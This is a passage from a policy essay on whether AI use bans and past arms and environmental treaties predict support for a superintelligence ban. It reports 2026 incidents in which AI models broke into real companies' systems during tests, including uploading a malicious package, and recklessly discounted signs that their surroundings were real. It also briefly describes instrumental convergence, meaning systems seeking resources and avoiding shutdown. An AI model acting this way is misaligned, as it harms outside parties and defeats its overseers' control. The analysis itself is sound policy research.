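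Supporters of the ban on social scoring usually pointed to China, where local governments had run pilot schemes that scored residents. No European government was scoring its citizens' general conduct, but a few systems came close. Gladsaxe, a Danish municipality, designed a model to find children at risk by giving their families points: 3,000 for a parent's mental illness, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dental appointment. Public criticism helped end the project before it spread. In the Netherlands, a system called SyRI combined government data to look for welfare fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods, until a court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that it violated the right to private life. These cases gave legislators some reason to worry, but Denmark and the Netherlands had dealt with them without a ban on social scoring.

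The evidence on subliminal manipulation was weaker still. The most famous experiment, in which an American cinema supposedly sold more popcorn and cola by flashing hidden messages in 1957, was a publicity stunt. Dutch psychologists found in 2006 that flashing a brand name too fast to notice made people more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were thirsty. That was a laboratory study without any AI, and the effect was far milder than the serious harm the draft law described. There seems to have been no documented European case of an AI system injuring anyone through subliminal techniques.

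These bans support the precedent argument because they show that governments don't always wait for victims before banning a use of AI. In Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU banned some uses before they had hurt anyone in Europe.

But precaution required little sacrifice in both cases, so nobody had much reason to demand proof. Everyone also agreed that a government could score its residents and that this would hurt people with low scores. Legislators were unsure whether any European government would try. By contrast, experts disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence soon, and whether its makers would lose control of it if they did.

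### What the break-ins of 2026 revealed

Frontier AI now also has some documented incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reviewed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

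Meta and Google also acknowledged similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Because developers had a commercial interest in keeping quiet about such failures, their admissions are fairly strong evidence that the break-ins happened.

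The incidents show that current models can break into real companies' systems without anyone intending it, and that several leading developers' test setups were not secure enough to stop them. Anthropic also judged that its models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. This suggests that a faulty network setting was not the whole problem, since a more careful model would have stopped when it noticed the evidence.

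These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe. The models were doing a version of what testers had asked them to do, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. People discovered the break-ins and could still turn the models off. To argue from these incidents to human extinction, one has to assume that future models will be much more capable, that they will pursue goals their makers don't want, and that nobody will manage to stop them. The incidents make the second assumption somewhat more believable but provide little evidence about the third.

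The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warned about frontier AI in September 2026. The General Assembly created this panel of 40 experts in 2025 to summarise existing research for governments without prescribing policy. Its warnings carry some authority with governments that distrust American companies, but they shouldn't count as separate evidence of harm because they are based on that research.

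The break-ins are better evidence for narrow measures than for broad ones. A government could cite them directly to justify requiring secure testing or banning the release of models that hack without permission. The case for banning superintelligence also depends on the disputed assumptions.

### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

The largest survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent put the chance at 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Most respondents still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

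Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the basic arguments for expecting trouble, which holds that systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Still, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

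Skilled forecasters have been less worried. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. Superforecasters have a worse record on AI than on other subjects, however. On average, those in the tournament gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached it in July 2025.

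The institute then tried to find out why people disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discuss the risk for weeks. Afterwards, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds, but they expected one of the most promising to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

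That is a reason to doubt that a few more years of evidence will settle the argument, and not to expect too much from the break-ins, which happened after all these surveys. The two groups agreed much more about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do severe damage to humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come.

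#### Can anyone put a number on it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such percentages. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a forecast. Forecasters can use past cases, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk of asteroid strikes from earlier impacts, but AI has never wiped out a species like ours. They can use a well-tested theory, but none exists for this question. Or they can rely on personal judgment, but nobody can check it, because forecasters have no track record on events this rare.

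Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argues that even a very capable model would affect the world gradually, because organisations take years to change how they work. It also argues that people can control a system that isn't perfectly well-behaved by limiting its access, monitoring it and keeping audit records. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading, because these would concentrate power in a few companies and would fail badly once somebody evaded them. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents.

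The break-ins offer some support to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that ordinary security measures would have prevented them, but several of the world's richest AI companies failed to apply those measures properly. The argument from slow adoption also doesn't cover this case, because the models reached real systems during testing, before any customer had to adopt them.

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price criticises a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that a possible harm of this size deserves attention even when it is unlikely. A one in a thousand chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

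This is a good argument for research, testing and reporting, which cost little. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, which would also deprive people of any benefits superintelligence might bring. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against such a ban, because if the chance could be one in ten or one in a million, a government can't use the expected number of deaths to decide how much the ban is worth. But a government that can't estimate the risk also has no basis for calling it acceptable, so their objection doesn't support continuing development either. And if a loss of control would be permanent, a government that waited for the kind of evidence that led to the nudification ban would act too late for a ban to help.

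### What voters want

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September. Sixty-four per cent said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8 per cent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same overall share, 63 per cent, in February. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did.

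About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. The public seems to care less about beating China in AI than the Trump administration does.

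Many people also worry about extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of people were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. But people can be concerned that something "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. The more common worry is closer to the reasoning behind use bans.

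#### Support depends on the other options

Public support for a ban depends heavily on the question asked. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in September 2026 that the polling firm Data for Progress had surveyed over 1,300 likely voters and more than two-thirds agreed with the Sanders–Casar proposal. The proposal combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the poll didn't measure support for the ban alone.

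An earlier poll for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute (2025), found similar support. Just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe.

Support for stopping AI development falls when people can choose something milder. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 30 per cent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In June, a poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative it offered. The institute campaigns for regulation, but its finding is consistent with Quinnipiac's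 poll, in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

A legislator could cite a real poll in which two-thirds of voters support a ban, and an opponent could cite another in which fewer than a third want even a temporary stop. The polls with several options are probably the better guide to a real debate, because opponents of a ban would offer voters a milder law.

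Concern that AI will cause human extinction has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Concern has grown overall, but it may become harder to pass a ban with votes from both parties.

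### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some campaigners for use bans fear that warnings about superintelligence will draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. If they are right, campaigns for the two kinds of ban compete for public attention, so the success of one could hurt the other.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this with three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of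 the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how serious they would be.

The headlines about extinction raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than existential ones.

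One exception came from the second experiment, where people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They found no such effect in the larger third experiment, so the drop may have been chance.

The experiments are good evidence against the simple form of the worry, that readers have a limited amount of concern and direct it at the most frightening story. But they measured the effect of a few headlines on one occasion, and years of news coverage might work differently. They also studied members of the public, while the more serious version of the worry is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities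 to AI, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Regulators' attention could be limited even if voters can worry about two things at once, because a committee can hold only so many hearings.

The argument that extinction talk takes over institutions has weak steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success both attracted the investment and made people more worried about where AI was heading. Investment and worry would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

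The European record also counts against a strong form of the worry that debate about extinction distracts legislators from present harms. In 2023, amid very public warnings about extinction, legislators wrote Article 5 and the duties on powerful models into the same law. They banned nudification tools three years later, while the debate about superintelligence was growing. A committee with less time might have had to choose between the two issues, but the EU has so far addressed both.

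## Have earlier prohibitions led to bans on things worth far more?

Supporters of successful bans have tried several times to extend them to something more valuable. Diplomats used the treaty protecting the ozone layer as a model for limiting greenhouse gases. Campaigners who won a ban on landmines moved on to cluster munitions and then to nuclear weapons. A treaty banning some nuclear tests led to a treaty banning all of them 33 years later.

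### From the ozone layer to the climate

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sunlight that causes skin cancer. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve CFC use by 1998, and later agreed to end it almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

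According to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took Montreal's targets and timetables, which differed between countries, as a model. But they left out Montreal's trade penalties, which forbid members to trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. The Canadian politician Elizabeth May, in *The Montreal Protocol*, blames the omission on pressure the negotiators faced after the World Trade Organization was created.

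#### What each treaty would cost the United States

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the two treaties fared differently mainly because American officials expected Montreal to be a bargain and Kyoto to be a bad deal. The table gives the expected effects on the United States in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for Montreal, 1990 dollars for Kyoto). Sunstein took the Montreal figures from the Environmental Protection Agency and compiled the Kyoto figures from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

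| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, made by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, made by the United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, the United States would get about 170 dollars in benefits for every dollar it spent on Montreal, and about 4 cents for every dollar spent on Kyoto. Most of Montreal's benefit came from preventing millions of American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did it, so it had no reason to fear stopping alone, unlike a state in an arms race. Kyoto offered Americans much less because it set no limits for China or India and economists expected most climate damage to occur in other countries.

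The Senate voted 80 to 2 in 1987 for strong action on ozone. Ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it.

The Kyoto estimates are much less certain than the table makes them look. Scott Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, concluded that the treaty's total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made their cuts as cheaply as possible. Sunstein didn't insist on any particular figure, and his explanation requires only that officials at the time believed Kyoto's costs to the country would exceed its benefits to the country.

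#### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, at first attacked the science. One of its executives told a Senate panel that the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer was purely speculative. But by 1986 the company supported an international freeze on CFC emissions, and it later promised to stop making CFCs.

Sunstein thinks several things changed DuPont's mind. In 1985 scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the danger harder to dismiss. CFCs were not especially profitable, and selling them hurt the company's reputation. DuPont had also made progress on substitutes that it could sell to the same customers. A treaty would create a world market for the substitutes and stop foreign competitors from undercutting them with cheap CFCs.

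It also helped that the United States had banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans in 1978, while leaving them legal in refrigerators. According to Sunstein, such rules gave American companies a strong reason to look for alternatives and left them with less to lose from an international treaty. This is good evidence for the precedent argument, because a cheap ban on one use of a product made it easier to restrict the product itself.

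But it took nine years, new evidence and new products to get from the American spray can ban to the Montreal Protocol. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the ozone talks said they would not have supported the ban if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. European governments, whose chemical companies still sold CFCs for spray cans, resisted strict limits until late in the negotiations.

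In 1997 oil and coal companies had no cheap substitute ready to sell. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, added in a reply to Sunstein's article that many more activities cause climate change than deplete the ozone layer. A ban on more capable AI models would face a similar problem, because DuPont could sell its customers another refrigerant, while a frontier developer has nothing comparable to offer investors who paid for its next model.

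#### Was Montreal a misleading model?

Barrett believes climate negotiators copied the wrong part of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. He attributes much of the treaty's success to its trade rule. As Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains, each country that joined made the market smaller for those that stayed out. Targets without such a rule let a country benefit from other countries' cuts while making none itself.

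Adding trade penalties to Kyoto might not have solved the problem. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warned that severe trade restrictions might lack credibility. That seems plausible, because factories use fossil fuels to make almost everything, and a country that refused to buy those goods would also hurt itself. Barrett proposed separate, linked agreements on individual gases. The political scientist David Victor also criticised the ozone model in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011), arguing that climate diplomats had borrowed tools from easier environmental problems.

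Governments later extended the Montreal Protocol to one group of greenhouse gases. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the treaty's members agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80 per cent over about three decades. They kept the treaty's existing arrangements, including the fund that helps poorer countries switch chemicals and the ban on trading controlled chemicals with countries outside the agreement.

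The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. Chemours, the company that took over DuPont's refrigerant business, supported it and had newer refrigerants to sell. Kigali shows that governments can use existing institutions to extend a ban to a different kind of harm. But it didn't require a much bigger sacrifice from the industry, so it is weak evidence that governments can extend a low-cost ban to something that would cost far more to give up.

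Montreal also helped the climate more directly, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The atmospheric scientist Alan Betts says in *A miraculous protocol saved the ozone layer* that Montreal reduced warming by five times as much as Kyoto did.

### From landmines to nuclear weapons

A 1980 treaty required armies to keep landmines away from civilians, but many armies ignored it. In 1992, six organisations began the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, 2022) reports that by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries.

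Any member could block a decision at the 1980 treaty's conference, and in 1995 only 14 governments supported a ban on anti-personnel mines. Campaigners and supportive governments therefore left the conference and wrote a separate treaty without the reluctant states. In 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, which bans making, storing, trading and using the mines.

Many of the same organisations then campaigned against cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Some of these explosives fail to go off and can kill people years later. Steve Goose, who co-founded the landmine campaign, describes in the Harvard Gazette's *One win against weapons could fuel another* (2018) how campaigners, sympathetic governments and the Red Cross worked together, using much the same method as before. Ninety-four countries signed the resulting treaty in 2008.

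The cluster munitions treaty also borrowed wording from the landmine treaty. Members of both promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, although the definitions leave room for exceptions. Australia, for example, made sure the cluster munitions treaty would let it keep artillery shells that release two anti-tank explosives. Scharre and Lamberth think the apparent simplicity makes the ban stronger, because "no cluster munitions" is a much clearer rule than one that openly bans some and permits others. They conclude that the landmine ban "likely enabled" the one on cluster munitions.

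#### The same methods against nuclear weapons

Governments without nuclear weapons began organising conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. By 2015, 159 states had supported a joint statement of concern, according to the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Follow-up initiatives and challenges* traces the effort to experience and partnerships from the cluster munitions campaign.

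Supporters again avoided a forum where opponents had a veto, and 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations in 2017. The treaty repeats the promise "never under any circumstances" and, like the cluster munitions treaty, requires members to help victims.

But none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear ban. Seven of them, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined none of the three treaties. Britain and France joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions but rejected the nuclear ban. Canada led the talks on landmines and Norway led those on cluster munitions, but neither has joined the nuclear ban. Both belong to NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence.

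The campaign to ban nuclear weapons failed to persuade nuclear-armed governments because they believed these weapons protected them from attack. The evidence of harm was strong. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people, and survivors have described the effects for decades. The campaign also had experienced organisers and a treaty text that had worked before.

In 2017, Human Rights Watch's *Preventing Suffering Through Humanitarian Disarmament* predicted that states outside the nuclear ban would find it increasingly hard to oppose. In 2026, Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* reported that 101 countries had joined or were joining, but that none of them had nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired that February.

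At their first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, the members adopted a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a way to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but not on how to pay for it in the long term. The ban can do some good without the nuclear powers, but it hasn't removed any of their weapons. A ban on superintelligence that left out the United States and China would achieve even less, because those are the countries most likely to build it.

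#### When a banned weapon becomes useful again

The landmine ban did change behaviour. By 2022 its members had removed or destroyed more than 53 million stored mines. Some countries outside it also changed their policies. In 2014, for example, the United States promised to stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since made mines look valuable again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. Scharre and Lamberth suggested in 2022 that, after the Cold War, many governments might have felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using. If so, the original ban was poor evidence of what those governments would accept once they valued the weapon.

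### From some nuclear tests to all of them

In the 1950s, nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists found traces of it in milk and children's teeth. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but they could still test underground.

Exempting underground tests still allowed the treaty to reduce fallout, because those tests released far less of it. The exemption also avoided a dispute over inspections. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes without them, and Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many to allow. Because underground testing remained legal, the three governments gave up little military power. The United States carried out more than half of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing. France and China refused to join, and tested in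 the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

The 1963 treaty may even have delayed a full ban, because it greatly reduced the fallout that had frightened the public. Negotiators made some progress in the 1970s, including a limit on the size of American and Soviet underground tests. But according to *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, talks on a full ban ended before Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, after disagreements over how to check compliance.

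The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. Its text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". That phrase comes almost exactly from the 1963 treaty. The main change was to remove the list of places where the prohibition applied.

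By then the leading nuclear powers had much less to lose from a full ban than in 1963. The Cold War had ended. The United States and Russia had results from hundreds of tests, and they could use computers and laboratory experiments to maintain their existing weapons. Monitoring had also improved. According to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, the treaty's network of more than 300 stations has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

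#### A ban that never took effect

The 1996 test ban treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries and lacks it from nine. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when it received 48 of the 67 votes it needed.

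According to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, countries that haven't ratified the treaty usually point to a rival that hasn't either. Because the treaty isn't in force, its organisation can't send inspectors to a suspected test site.

Yet testing almost stopped. The Korea Times quotes Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, as saying that countries have carried out more than 2,000 tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty can't be the only cause, because Russia, Britain and the United States had already stopped testing before 1996. The restraint may not last. European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation* reports that in late 2025 President Trump accused China and Russia of testing secretly and said the United States should respond with tests of its own.

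The leading nuclear powers stopped testing after they had learned most of what they needed from the tests. Governments that banned superintelligence would have to stop before anyone had built it. They would keep the benefits of existing models, but they could not wait until a more powerful system had made further development unnecessary.

### Horror weighed against military usefulness

Scharre and Lamberth examined attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the present. They group the causes of success into whether governments want a limit (desirability) and whether they can make it work (feasibility). Desirability depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately or threatens political stability.

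They consider military value the most important influence on desirability, and illustrate this by comparing nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering, but governments keep them because nothing else has the same effect. Most governments have given up chemical weapons, which are useful but not decisive, and which an enemy could use in return. Horror can therefore lead governments to give up a weapon of some value, but it has not yet led powerful states to give up one they think they need.

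In their account, a limit is more feasible when the rules are clear, countries are able to obey them, there is some way to see whether others are obeying, and only a few countries need to agree. Complete bans have usually lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some situations. In both world wars, for example, navies abandoned limits on how they could use submarines.

New weapons are easier to ban in that armies don't yet depend on them, but governments may not want to give up something whose value they don't know. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on new weapons work better when they target a weapon's purpose than when they rely on technical details that may change. The 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently has succeeded partly for this reason. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, relies on an arithmetic threshold that progress can make obsolete.

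The last influence they discuss is closest to the precedent argument. Successful limits often build on earlier ones for similar technologies, as the cluster munitions ban probably did. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whose work they summarise, adds that an existing treaty may help later limits unless new technology makes the weapon more useful. That exception matters for frontier AI, since developers build more capable models mainly to make them more useful than earlier ones.

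Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on particular military uses may be possible. They compare a rule of "no AI" to a promise in the late nineteenth century not to industrialise. A superintelligence ban would be narrower, because existing models would stay legal. It would also involve few countries at first, which should help. But if officials expect superintelligence to be decisive in war, its military value would be a greater obstacle to a ban than any the landmine campaign faced. The danger of losing control of it could outweigh that value if officials believed the danger was real.

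### How much can three cases prove?

These three histories are a small and biased sample. People remember the landmine campaign because it won and its organisers went on to campaign against other weapons, whereas a ban that led to no others leaves no sequence to study. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) lists bans on biological weapons in 1972, chemical weapons in 1993, mines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. The list leaves out failures and doesn't show who refused to join, which makes progress look steady. Sunstein likewise warned that his comparison of Montreal and Kyoto had only two data points.

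There are few better cases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear international arms agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War. Researchers can't run a statistical test on so few cases, each with its own political circumstances.

Even a large sample could mislead, because the same conditions may produce both the first ban and the second. Suppose governments are cooperative in half of all decades and suspicious in the other half. In a cooperative decade, each of two treaties has a 60 per cent chance of passing; in a suspicious decade, each has a 10 per cent chance, and neither treaty affects the other. If the first passes, the decade is probably cooperative, and the second has a 53 per cent chance. If the first fails, the second has only a 25 per cent chance. The second treaty would therefore pass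 about twice as often when the first had passed, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the first had helped.

Something like this could have happened in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War made it easier to ban both nuclear tests and landmines. Similarly, the 2006 war in Lebanon left many unexploded cluster munitions, which gave governments a reason to ban them unrelated to the landmine treaty.

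Tracing people, money and wording from one campaign to the next can help show whether an earlier ban influenced a later one or both had the same causes. The landmine campaign almost certainly shaped the later treaties, because the same organisers reused its methods and even its phrases. But a campaign can shape the text of a treaty without making governments more willing to sign it. The American spray can ban is a stronger case of influence because it changed what companies had to lose, though nobody can know what would have happened in the 1980s without it.

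Comparing one country's responses to different bans also removes some of the uncertainty. Britain and France accepted the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, but refused to give up nuclear weapons when similar campaigners pressed them to nine years later. Worse international relations in 2017 could also explain the refusal, but both countries had kept their nuclear weapons through the friendlier 1990s. The difference in military value is therefore the most likely explanation. Their earlier signatures may have made them slightly more willing to consider a nuclear ban, but any effect was too small to change what they did.

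## Do the differences stop political support from carrying over?

Like weapons treaties, AI bans vary in what they require people to give up, and dividing them into use bans and frontier capability bans misses much of that variation. The table rates four limits on uses and three on capabilities. The ratings are rough judgements, and someone who read the evidence differently might change a few.

| Ban | Who would lose | Money and military power at stake | Evidence of harm | Result so far |
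|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Many organisations, each slightly | Low | Weak in Europe | Banned in the EU |
| Live facial recognition by police | Police forces, which are well organised | Medium | Strong for facial recognition in general | Banned in the EU, with exceptions |
| Nudification tools | A few small, unpopular companies | Low | Strong | Banned in the EU |
| Mass surveillance under military contracts | Defence and intelligence agencies | High | Disputed | US Department of War refused the limit |
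| AI help with weapons of mass destruction | A few developers | Low if narrow, high if broad | Early warning signs | Mostly left to companies |
| Unauthorised self-replication | A few developers | Low if narrow, high if broad | Early warning signs | Mostly left to companies |
| Superintelligence | A few developers and their investors | Very high | Disputed | Bills only |

The three differences do not always separate the two kinds of ban. Use bans tend to have scattered losers, low stakes and strong evidence, and capability bans tend to have the opposite, but only a ban on superintelligence fits this pattern in all three respects. Legislators banned social scoring with little evidence from Europe. Limits on live facial recognition fall on the police, who are organised and respected. The makers of nudification tools are few, but they had no allies in government. The Department of War fought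 Anthropic's contract even though it restricted only how the military used the model. Narrow capability bans on weapons help and self-replication would be only a small loss to developers.

Of these differences, the stakes best match which bans passed. The EU banned both low-stakes uses, with exceptions for the police, while the American government refused the high-stakes limit. Evidence of harm is a worse guide, since the EU banned both social scoring, which had little such evidence, and facial recognition, which had plenty. But seven hand-picked cases can't prove much, and the bans that passed are all European, so the pattern may partly reflect how the EU works.

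Low stakes also can't be enough on their own to get a ban passed. If they were, governments would already have passed narrow bans on AI that can help with weapons or replicate itself. Perhaps they haven't because the leading developers' existing safeguards reduce the demand for a law, or because a narrow ban on an ability is hard to write.

### How much does one ban reveal about the next?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* answers doubts about whether international red lines are possible by listing treaties, from the ban on biological weapons to the High Seas Treaty. The list is good evidence that governments can agree on prohibitions, but it is less useful for judging the chances of a particular ban, because some bans require so little sacrifice that they can pass almost anywhere.

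Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a frontier capability ban is feasible in a country. The country would pass a ban on social scoring with probability 0.95 if a frontier capability ban is feasible, and with probability 0.80 if it isn't, because hardly anyone would oppose a ban on social scoring. With these invented figures, seeing the social scoring ban pass would raise the observer's estimate only from 10 to about 12 per cent. Passing a ban that few people oppose is therefore weak evidence that a frontier capability ban is feasible.

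Among 1,000 such countries, a frontier ban would be feasible in 100, and 95 of those would ban social scoring. Of the 900 where a frontier ban is infeasible, 720 would also ban social scoring. A frontier ban would therefore be feasible in 95 of the 815 countries that ban social scoring, or about 11.7 per cent. An observer who sees a country ban social scoring should raise their estimate of the chance that a frontier ban is feasible there from 10 per cent to about 11.7 per cent.

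A failed use ban would be more informative about the prospects of a frontier ban than a successful one, because a government that can't pass the easier use ban probably can't pass a frontier ban either. Of the 185 countries that didn't ban social scoring, a frontier ban would be feasible in only 5 (2.7 per cent).

A ban on an AI use that powerful groups want would also be much better evidence that a frontier ban is feasible. Suppose a country prohibited its own armed forces from using AI for mass surveillance, and that such a law had a 60 per cent chance of passing if a frontier ban was feasible there but only a 10 per cent chance if it was not. The same calculation would raise the observer's belief that a frontier ban is feasible from 10 to 40 per cent. Campaigners who want to show that governments will restrict frontier AI would learn more from one such law than from several more bans on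 uses that nobody powerful wants.

Counting easily passed bans as separate evidence can also mislead. Eight independent bans with the same probabilities as the social scoring ban would raise the observer's belief to about 31 per cent. But the EU passed its eight original prohibitions in one law, after one negotiation, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than eight.

### How could a use ban help to cause a frontier ban?

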